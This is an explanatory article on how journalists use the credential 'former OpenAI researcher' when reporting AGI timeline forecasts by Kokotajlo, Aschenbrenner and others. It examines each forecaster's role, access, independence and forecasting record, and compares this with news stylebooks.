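# "Former OpenAI researcher" as a credential in news coverage of AGI forecasts

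## The forecasters, the label and what it can imply

Since 2024, journalists, podcast hosts and social media users have applied the label "former OpenAI researcher", or "ex-OpenAI", to several people who forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. After leaving OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, these forecasters told the public how soon they expected AGI and what they feared would come with it.

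In an April 2025 New York Times column, reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, Kevin Roose introduces Daniel Kokotajlo as "a former OpenAI researcher" who left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. In the next sentence, Roose adds that Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team, which studied policy and risk, and wrote internal reports there on how the race for AGI might unfold. A few paragraphs later, Roose also calls Leopold Aschenbrenner a "former OpenAI researcher" but doesn't describe his job there.

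The label "former OpenAI researcher" means only that OpenAI once paid the person for something that somebody called research. Readers don't learn which team the person joined, how long they stayed, whether they worked on training models, what unpublished results they could see, or on what terms they left. If readers fill these gaps with favourable assumptions, the forecast gains authority, meaning they believe it more because of who made it. The person's actual role and access may or may not justify that extra belief. Their role, whether modest or central, also doesn't determine whether the forecast comes true.

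Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within about three years. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to study how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and Aschenbrenner published the long essay *Situational Awareness* that June. Jacob Coxon researched model training at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, is a useful comparison because Roose introduces him by his record of forecasting world events.

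Forecasters as well as journalists use the label. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents Kokotajlo as "a former OpenAI researcher" whose earlier predictions have held up well. It lists "experience at OpenAI" among five things that informed the scenario, along with trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and past forecasting successes.

### AGI and timelines

Roose calls AGI "a fuzzy term", and forecasters have tried to avoid this problem by choosing more definite milestones. The AI Futures Project uses several. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, similarly define a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than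 have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the project treats as its working definition of AGI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

These milestones may arrive at different times. In a whiteboard sketch for Roose, Kokotajlo put the superhuman coder in early 2027 and the superintelligent AI researcher in late 2027 or early 2028. Whether two forecasters agree therefore depends on which milestones they mean as well as the dates they give.

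A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or another stated level of AI will arrive. Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years, but a headline usually gives only one. The modal year is the most likely year, and the median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The two differ when a forecast is lopsided, and AGI forecasts usually are, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive decades from now. The figures below are for an invented forecaster writing in early 2025.

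| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 9% | 12% |
| 2027 | 18% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 9% | 66% |
| 2031 to 2035 (five years together) | 17% | 83% |
| Later, or never | 17% | – |

This forecaster's modal year for AGI is 2027, but they give a 70% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year. The cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029, which makes 2029 the median. A newspaper could accurately print either "most likely in 2027" or "even odds by 2029".

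When *AI 2027* was published, 2027 was its authors' modal year and their medians were somewhat later, according to a November 2025 note on the scenario's website. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 at 2028 and Lifland's at 2031. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024, and that moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The title spread more widely than that qualification. In January 2026 the project complained that newspapers had compared its old modal year with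 newer medians, but conceded that it had not given the old medians much prominence.

### What people at an AI company do and see

The word "researcher" can cover people who did different kinds of work. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to let staff speak openly about risks, and its thirteen signatories called themselves "current and former employees". A SiliconANGLE story published the same day, *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024), described them as machine learning researchers, though at least Kokotajlo had come from governance work.

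Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large amount of data. Pretraining researchers typically run small trials, measure how the model's errors fall as they add data and computing power, and use the trend to plan the next big run. They normally know roughly how large that run will be and see signs of how good the new model is well before the public does. Coxon described his work as three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press, in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), shortened this to three years of "research", omitting "pretraining", the word that would have told readers most about what he was in a position to see.

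Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers and users intend. They often test models before release, so they see failures that the company may never publish. They have less need to know the size or schedule of the next training run, though they may well hear about it. Aschenbrenner's team did this kind of work.

Governance and policy staff study regulation, risk and the likely course of the technology. They would normally read strategy papers and whatever results their technical colleagues share, and would seldom handle the training itself. They still shouldn't be ranked last as forecasters, because a forecast of AGI is partly a forecast about spending, competition and governments. Kokotajlo wrote reports on those subjects as part of his job, which many pretraining researchers have probably never done.

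A job title is still only a rough guide to access, because companies also restrict information project by project. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was developing its projects under "tenting", a system that limits information about a project to team members who have been briefed on it, and that it had applied such rules to its o1 model. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, recalled in Gizmodo's account that the company had separate Slack workspaces with layered permissions and that employees sometimes learned news from the press first. Both accounts date from 2025, the year after Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner left. They establish that an OpenAI job does not necessarily bring wide access, but not what either man saw while he worked there.

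Willison (2025) relays French-Owen's account that OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during the year or so he spent there, and that by the end he was among the longest-serving 30 percent. Without employment dates, readers cannot tell whether a "former OpenAI researcher" helped build the company or worked there only briefly.

### Expertise, inside information and independence

A reader who trusts a forecast more because of the label may be assuming that the forecaster has technical expertise, inside information, or independence from the company. A forecaster can have any of these without the others, and each requires different evidence.

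Technical expertise means understanding current systems well enough to judge what later ones will do. Evidence of it includes the person's team, time at the company, published papers and the models they helped build. Having worked at OpenAI is also some evidence, since the company presumably hires people it thinks are capable. But building AI and predicting its progress are different skills, and the natural evidence of forecasting skill is a set of dated predictions that other people can score. Kokotajlo has one in "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post from August 2021. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so any credit he gets for it doesn't come from having worked there. Lifland's equivalent is first place on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which also doesn't depend on working at an AI company.

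Hilton and colleagues wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do. Before crediting a particular forecaster with any of it, a reader would want to know what that person could see, how old the knowledge was when the forecast came out, and whether the forecast relies on it. A secret from early 2024 may be public or obsolete by 2026. Comparing the person's forecasts from before, during and after the job also helps. If the forecast dates barely moved, access probably added little. If they moved sharply soon after the person arrived, access may be the reason, although public events in the same months could also explain the change.

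People outside OpenAI, including newspaper readers, often can't tell whether a former researcher saw anything important there. OpenAI, in its policy on raising concerns, distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret, so a former employee may have seen something decisive and be unable to publish it. When a forecaster argues from public data, anyone can check the argument, so the label matters less.

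The word "former" suggests independence, because current employees have a salary to protect and often company shares, while people who have left seem free to say what they think. In 2024 that was a risky inference to make about people leaving OpenAI. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress who wrote to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman that year, cited revelations that the company had routinely bound employees for life not to criticise it. Those who broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, Kokotajlo refused to sign such an agreement when he resigned and so put millions of dollars at risk. That makes his refusal strong evidence of his independence from OpenAI, but it is not evidence of what he knew.

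A reader would also want to know whether a forecaster still holds shares in the company and who pays them now. Former employees may have acquired new interests since leaving. The AI Futures Project exists to publish forecasts of this kind, and Roose notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland both have ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has issued dire warnings about AI for years. Forecasters also tend to become more independent of a former employer as their inside knowledge goes out of date. Someone who resigned last week has the most current knowledge but probably the most remaining ties to the company.

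### The episodes, and where timelines stand now

Most of the coverage gathers around five dates.

- June 2024: the *Right to Warn* letter appears on 4 June, and Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* in the same month.
- April 2025: *AI 2027* appears on 3 April, and Roose's column in the same week.
- January 2026: several newspapers report that Kokotajlo has put back his dates, as in Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. His group publishes its clarification on 27 January.
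- September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation on 8 September in posts that reach more than 100 million people overnight. On 30 September Kokotajlo testifies to a US Senate subcommittee, as he records on the blog of the AI Futures Project.
- November 2026: on 10 November Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors sharply shorten their timelines.

The 2025 argument over whether a date as early as 2027 was even plausible is therefore out of date. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, likewise reported experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with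 what happened over the previous 18 months. He found that AI experts and superforecasters (the people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) had expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

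## What Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner did at OpenAI, and what their forecasts rested on

Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner both left OpenAI in April 2024. Kokotajlo had spent about two years there working on how AI might develop, and Aschenbrenner had spent about one year researching how to control it. Neither man's main job was training the company's models.

### Kokotajlo's two years in governance

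Kokotajlo took a master's degree in philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2017 and continued there as a doctoral student. TIME reports that he joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, and Fortune (2024) reports that he quit in April 2024. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, describes the job on its *About Us* page as governance research "on scenario planning".

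Scenario planning means writing out, step by step, how a situation might develop, so that an organisation can prepare for it. The internal reports Roose mentions, on how the race for AGI might unfold, fit that description, and so does *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's experience was therefore more relevant than the word "governance" might suggest, since OpenAI paid him to do much the same work. But readers who see only "former OpenAI researcher" are more likely to picture someone who builds models.

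According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, and he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. He had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but published it only after leaving. If OpenAI hired him partly because of the post, as Scott Alexander implies, readers who give him credit for both the post and the job are partly counting the same evidence twice.

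Kokotajlo wrote on his LessWrong profile, quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, that he quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. By refusing the non-disparagement clause, he risked losing equity that TIME puts at about $2 million. In May 2024 he confirmed that he had kept his vested equity, though he did not know he would when he refused. If he still holds the stake, it is hard to know which way it would bias him. Shareholders gain when investors expect AGI soon, but they may lose if governments act on warnings about it.

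### Aschenbrenner's year on the Superalignment team

Aschenbrenner came to AI from economics. In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, Goldman (2025) reports that he entered Columbia University at 15, graduated as valedictorian at 19 and co-wrote a paper with the economist Philip Trammell. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team.

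He described the team's task in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. AI companies make chatbots behave well partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The method fails when people can no longer judge the answers, as when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. The team was looking for a method to replace it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at OpenAI in the same period, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had also pushed forward a stalled proposal to watermark ChatGPT's text.

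Aschenbrenner's research was on AI systems themselves, so his work was closer than Kokotajlo's to what "OpenAI researcher" suggests, though he did it for about half as long. He told Patel that he left just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares vest.

Woo and Palazzolo broke the news of Aschenbrenner's dismissal in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had written a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he called normal practice at the time. He recalled that when he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. In an earlier memo, he said, he had called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign spies. He had shared that memo with board members and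 received a formal warning, and he said the company told him this warning was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI disputes this. Goldman cites a spokesperson's statement that the security concerns Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagrees with many of his later claims. Futurism's *Puppet Masters* reports another statement, in which OpenAI said it shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with how he had characterised its work. Neither statement identifies the secret in the document, so the only account of what it was is Aschenbrenner's.

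The disputed line matters here because it gives the same date as Aschenbrenner's essay. If the line was confidential, his public forecast matched an internal planning assumption. Aschenbrenner replied that the Superalignment team had already announced a four-year planning horizon. Counting from 2023, anyone could have arrived at 2027. A company may also plan for AGI to arrive early without thinking that the most likely outcome.

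According to the interview, the internal version of the document referred to a future computing cluster, and Aschenbrenner removed the reference before he sent the document out. This is better evidence of access, because he evidently knew something about OpenAI's hardware plans that he considered too sensitive to share.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he turned down close to $1 million in equity because he would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get it. That is good evidence of his independence from OpenAI. But when he published the essay, he also launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which buys shares in companies likely to gain from AI. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, and a spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all his net worth in it. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, sees this as Aschenbrenner backing his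 views with his own money. He would lose money if he were wrong, but the fund also gives him a reason to persuade other investors that he is right.

### How "Situational Awareness" gets to 2027

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means an AI system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he measures how far OpenAI scaled up its models between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and estimates that companies will scale them up by about as much again by the end of 2027. He compares GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's, and thinks another jump of that size would probably produce models that can outperform people with PhDs.

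Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of 10, two are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a company gets from each unit of compute. If a company uses 100 times the compute (2 OOMs) with methods that are 10 times as efficient (1 OOM), the effect is the same as using 1,000 times the compute (3 OOMs). Aschenbrenner adds the two and calls the sum "effective compute."

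| Driver | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | about 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible | Epoch AI's public estimates, investment trends, rumours of new clusters |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 | Epoch AI's studies, published papers, the prices AI companies charge |
| Effective compute (sum) | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 | The two rows above |
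| "Unhobbling" | raw model to chatbot | chatbot to agent | Published tests and his own judgement |

The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train and GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Over the longer run, the compute used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. The best data on efficiency came from image recognition, where the compute needed to reach a given score fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar trend for language models, with more uncertainty. Four years at that rate gives Aschenbrenner's two OOMs.

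His best guess for the total is a little higher than the sum of its parts, which is four OOMs (two of compute and two of efficiency), or a factor of 10,000. To reach five, a factor of 100,000, companies would need either better algorithms than he expects or a cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he describes as rumoured to be in the works at Microsoft and OpenAI. He told Patel that the news site The Information had reported on this plan, so he had a published source even for what he wrote about his former employer's future hardware.

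Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean removing avoidable limits on what a trained model can do, for instance by letting it use tools or work through a problem in steps. He cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates models, in which GPT-4's success rate on a set of tasks rose from 5% for the raw model to 20% at release and nearly 40% with later training and tools. He concedes that such gains are hard to express in orders of magnitude, but his forecast depends on them, because without them, he writes, we might be stuck with "merely expert chatbots".

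His most ambitious example is thinking time. GPT-4 could effectively use a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) to reason about a problem, and he likens this to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be like several months. To show that such thinking can substitute for a larger model, he cites a 2021 study of the board game Hex. Three months after the essay appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company was presumably working on it while Aschenbrenner was there, so inside knowledge could have helped him most on this point. But he may also have reasoned well from public research, and OpenAI restricted information about o1 to briefed staff, so he may not have known about it.

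He identifies data as a major source of uncertainty. Companies had already trained their models on much of the internet, and he concedes "a very real chance things stall out". He argues that they would find a way around the shortage, quoting a podcast remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and comparing better training to how a student works through a mathematics textbook. He notes that any actual results were proprietary, and he does not use any he may have seen at OpenAI, although this was the part of his argument that most needed them.

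### "SF-gossip" and "what we see"

In a one-sentence disclaimer, Aschenbrenner writes that although he used to work at OpenAI, everything in the essay comes from "publicly-available information, my own ideas, general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip". The disclaimer appears near the bottom of the website's opening page, below the table of contents, and on the dedication page of the PDF, before the introduction.

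Earlier on the same web page, he writes that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, have "situational awareness", and that he has found himself among them. He calls them the smartest people he has ever met and says they are the ones building the technology. The introduction ends with the sentence "Let me tell you what we see."

These passages are compatible. Aschenbrenner credits the few hundred with trusting trendlines, which anyone can look up, and he later writes that situational awareness "isn't actually that hard" if you look at the trends. But he has just said that the people who can see what is coming mostly work in or near the labs. A reader who knows he came from OpenAI could easily take "what we see" for inside information.

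In the disclaimer, Aschenbrenner also denies only using secrets from his own job, and he could still have learned a good deal from other people's. San Francisco gossip about AI presumably comes in large part from people who work at AI companies, and much of it is not public. He thanks Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Collin Burns, who all worked at OpenAI, for "formative discussions". He also had reason to word the disclaimer carefully, since OpenAI had fired him over an alleged leak two months earlier.

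He was less guarded in his interview with Patel than in the essay. He said that AGI had become real to him in 2023, the year he joined OpenAI, and that he could see "the cluster it's trained on, the rough combination of algorithms" and the people involved. He wrote in the essay that labs were "rumored" to be betting on new training methods, but he told Patel that one such method was something "everyone's working on right now".

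For particulars, though, he relied on outsiders. He cited a rumour in the newsletter SemiAnalysis for the size of the cluster behind GPT-4, OpenAI's own model. Patel asked whether the planned $100 billion cluster would draw one gigawatt or ten, and he said he didn't know. He repeated a story that OpenAI's leaders had once planned to start a bidding war for AGI between governments, but said he had heard it from other people and "not from my time at OpenAI".

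Some readers treated the essay as a summary of informed opinion. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned of "lots of speculation and projection" but recommended the essay as a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. A former OpenAI employee recalled that he previewed some of the essay's themes in a company-wide talk. His job seems to have taught him what people in the labs believed. That knowledge has some value because some of them had seen unpublished results, but people who talk to each other every day can make the same mistakes.

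### What "experience at OpenAI" added to "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say how much weight they gave to "experience at OpenAI", but they are more specific about some other inputs. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out how companies and governments might respond to advanced AI, and more than 100 people gave feedback on the scenario. Kokotajlo is the only one of the five authors whose biography mentions a job at OpenAI, but some of the feedback also came from people with OpenAI experience. The AI Futures Project thanks Jeffrey Wu, for example, whom Fortune lists among the safety researchers who left the company. It also thanks Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic.

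The tabletop exercises can't have influenced the date much. According to the AI Futures Project, each one starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder. The project considers this the last period for which the scenario is close to a robust prediction. The exercises helped the authors imagine what would happen next.

Kokotajlo later traced the source of the numbers with Lifland. His original median of 2027 was based on arguments about training AI agents at larger scale and on a crude early version of the project's benchmark model. An early draft used a simplified version of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson for the speed of progress after that. Compute estimates from early 2024 went directly into the scenario. He did not mention anything he had learned at OpenAI.

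Kokotajlo's job could still have influenced the forecast by shaping his median estimate. The team began work in early 2024, around the time he resigned, when two years of internal discussions were fresh in his mind. It is hard to tell how much those discussions mattered, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out while he worked there and changed many outsiders' timelines too.

The authors' published figures look like public ones. Their estimate for GPT-4's training, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, falls inside the Epoch AI range that Aschenbrenner used. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated, with "extremely wide uncertainty", that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Someone with current inside knowledge of a leading lab would probably have been more certain, at least about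 that lab.

Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI may have shaped the story in *AI 2027* more than its dates. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through a race with its competitors, and Kokotajlo had spent two years thinking about such races while working at a company that was in one. That experience probably made the scenario more realistic, but it may also have led him to carry over some of OpenAI's assumptions about how AI would develop.

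### The 2021 forecast and its grades

Kokotajlo's strongest credential as a forecaster is "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he imagined each year from 2022 to 2026. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user went through the first three years and extracted 35 predictions. The grader judged 19 of them totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partially correct and 7 totally incorrect. (The post prints column totals of 8 and 6 for the last two groups, but its yearly rows add up to 9 and 7.)

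The predictions became less accurate as they reached further ahead. The grader marked 7 of 9 as totally correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Of the 7 outright misses, 5 were for 2024. One would expect this decline from a good forecaster, but it is also a reason for some caution about longer forecasts.

The grading was fairly informal. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's collaborator. Kokotajlo had also written a story about one possible future rather than a list of predictions, so somebody had to decide which sentences counted as predictions. A different grader might have reached a noticeably different total.

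The other verdicts come from people with a stake in the answer. *AI 2027* concedes that the post got many things wrong but calls it surprisingly successful. It credits Kokotajlo with foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning (models that work through problems in steps), $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, joked in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed errors. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He had expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. The rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

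This record is impressive even if the graders were generous, and few people who make public predictions about AI have one that others can check in this way. Kokotajlo wrote the post before he joined OpenAI, so it is evidence of his skill rather than of inside access. He has recalled, though, that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI read it at the time and thought it seemed about right.

Kokotajlo's record also applies more directly to the early part of *AI 2027* than to the later part. In 2021 he mostly extended trends in AI capabilities and imagined their effects on society. *AI 2027* does the same for about the first two years of its scenario. In the scenario, AI then begins to speed up its own development, and events move much faster. Kokotajlo has called the newer scenario more speculative in this respect.

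### How much more the staff knew

Both men have commented on the gap between what AI companies know and what the public knows. Kokotajlo's recollection suggests that in 2021 people inside the labs already expected much of what later surprised everyone else. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that companies had until recently published their best techniques but now kept key ideas secret. He told Patel that a few years' lead in such ideas could be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

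If these remarks are right, some OpenAI employees knew valuable things that outsiders did not, but that doesn't mean they knew when AGI would arrive. A researcher who knows how to make training more efficient still has to guess how long the gains will continue and how much they will improve capabilities. None of the remarks includes an estimate of how many months ahead of the public a typical employee was. Aschenbrenner published two months after leaving OpenAI and Kokotajlo about a year after, so any lead Kokotajlo had would have shrunk more by the time he published.

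The table compares what each man did and could see with three things that readers may infer from the label.

| Possible inference | Forecaster | Role and access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Kokotajlo | Two years of governance research and scenario planning | Little sign of model-building; a good forecasting record that began before the job |
| Technical expertise | Aschenbrenner | About a year of research on controlling advanced AI | Direct research experience, but a forecast that leans on other people's published estimates |
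| Inside information | Kokotajlo | Internal work on the AGI race until April 2024 | Lists OpenAI experience as an input but ties no number to it |
| Inside information | Aschenbrenner | Knew of a future cluster that he treated as sensitive | Disclaims secrets from his job; cites public data and gossip |
| Independence | Kokotajlo | Resigned and refused a non-disparagement clause | Risked about $2 million, but still had his vested equity in May 2024 |
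| Independence | Aschenbrenner | Lost his job and refused a non-disclosure agreement | Gave up nearly $1 million, but runs a fund that bets on AI |

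## How newspapers and news sites described them

Most people who heard about these forecasts probably never read *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*, and instead learned who had made them from a few words in a news story. The headline may describe the forecaster with a label such as "former OpenAI researcher". The reporter then puts a short phrase beside the person's name at first mention. Further down, there may be a few sentences about what the person did, why they left and what they do now.

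Editors often write the headlines for reporters' articles and have room for only about ten words. BTW Media's *Former OpenAI researcher revises AGI timeline pushing superintelligence hopes into the 2030s* calls Kokotajlo a "former OpenAI governance researcher" in the text, but omits "governance" from the headline and the summary line at the top.

### Why the short phrase survives

Part of the reason is grammar. Journalists often put a description directly before a name, as in "former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner". Linguists call this a false title, because it looks like a real title such as "Professor" but only describes the person. English speakers prefer to put the longer parts of a sentence at the end, so false titles tend to be short and rarely include a team or dates. They may also make a job sound like a rank. "Former OpenAI researcher" has the same form as "former Vice President",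 though OpenAI has had many researchers.

A description after the name leaves room for more detail than one before it. Roose wrote "Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher" and then said when and why he left. The New York Times tells its writers to avoid false titles, which are descriptions placed before a name like a title, without "a" or "the". But the reprint of Roose's column in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, uses one for Aschenbrenner. An editor there may have deleted "the".

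News agencies also reuse descriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Telling the Story*, AP reporters commonly copy background from colleagues' earlier stories, which is acceptable if the passages are short, but they remain responsible for its accuracy. When the agency picks up a story from a member newspaper, it normally rewrites it to meet its own requirements, including length. Both practices favour short descriptions. Editors also tend to shorten stories from the bottom, so they are more likely to cut further details about a person than the phrase beside the name.

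The Guardian's January 2026 story about Kokotajlo's revised dates shows how little the phrase changes when other outlets carry a story. The Guardian's headline, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", also appears on the aggregator Briefly. The Irish Examiner dropped "leading" from the headline but kept "a former employee of OpenAI" beside his name.

*OpenAI-Aussteiger Kokotajlo*, an article in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, uses the same label in German, calling him "der frühere OpenAI-Forscher" (the former OpenAI researcher). The headline word "Aussteiger" means someone who has got out, and German speakers also use it for people who leave a sect or an extremist group. It therefore suggests independence more strongly than the English "former" does.

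The Star kept the details when it republished Roose's column. An outlet is probably more likely to drop such details when it rewrites another outlet's story than when it reprints it.

### What the stylebooks ask for

The Associated Press tells its reporters to give a source's full name and enough information to identify the person and explain why they are credible, including age, title, employer and hometown where appropriate. "Former OpenAI researcher" arguably meets this standard in three words. The instruction doesn't require reporters to include reasons to be cautious about a named source.

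The Associated Press is stricter about sources it does not name. They must be reliable and "in a position to have direct knowledge", and they may supply information but not opinion or speculation. Its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* calls for a description of the source that is as specific as possible, such as "a senior official in the agency directly involved in the discussions", and for the source's motive where relevant. An anonymous OpenAI employee's guess about when AGI will arrive would presumably break the rule against speculation. A former employee who gives their name can publish the same guess without any of these checks, even though readers have the same need to know what that person had access to.

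The BBC's rules deal more directly with bias. *Impartiality*, a section of its editorial guidelines, warns staff not to assume that contributors are unbiased. Staff may need to tell the audience about a contributor's affiliations, funding or particular viewpoints if the audience "would be misled" without that information. This applies to individual researchers and other experts as well as to people from think-tanks and charities. The current guidelines took effect on 1 September 2025, according to *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* in the trade magazine Broadcast.

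By that test, a broadcaster presenting Aschenbrenner's forecast would almost certainly have to mention his hedge fund. It is less clear that a broadcaster would have to mention Kokotajlo's place on the governance team, because that concerns his expertise and the BBC rule is mainly about interests and opinions. In these rules, neither organisation specifically asks reporters to say what a former employee worked on or for how long.

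Readers also seldom learn why a reporter chose a particular person. Trusting News' *Explain your sourcing*, a guide for journalists, says that journalists usually have reasons for their choice, but these "are invisible unless we explain them". It warns that readers may otherwise assume the journalist wanted to push an angle. A reporter could instead say that Kokotajlo wrote scenarios for OpenAI and that a forecast he published in 2021 has held up fairly well. That would tell readers more than the label does and take only about 15 more words.

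### Roose's column

Roose's column includes many details about Kokotajlo, most of them relevant to whether he had technical expertise, inside information or independence.

The label appears in the third paragraph with his reason for leaving, which supports his independence from the company. Roose also says that he left "last year", so any inside information was at least three months old by April 2025. (It was in fact about a year old.)

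In the fourth paragraph, Roose names the governance team. Readers who know that such teams don't normally train models will infer less about the researcher's technical expertise, but Roose doesn't explain this. The same sentence mentions the researcher's internal reports, which are the column's best evidence of inside information, since OpenAI presumably let the person writing them see some of its plans. Roose doesn't say which plans, or whether any of them influenced the forecast.

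Further down, Roose says that several predictions in "What 2026 Looks Like" proved prescient. This is evidence of Kokotajlo's skill as a forecaster, but Roose doesn't mention that Kokotajlo wrote the post before he joined OpenAI, so a reader could easily credit OpenAI with some of his success.

Two other details count against Kokotajlo's independence. Roose recalls Kokotajlo telling him in 2024 that there was a 70% chance AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and also mentions the ties to effective altruism. Someone who thinks the risk is that high has a strong motive to make people take early dates seriously. Kokotajlo may still have chosen his dates carefully, but a reader who knows only that he left OpenAI in protest might take him for a neutral observer.

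Roose also quotes a sceptic, Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Seattle research lab. Farhadi, who had reviewed *AI 2027*, said he was all for forecasts, but that this one "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence" or in how AI was actually developing.

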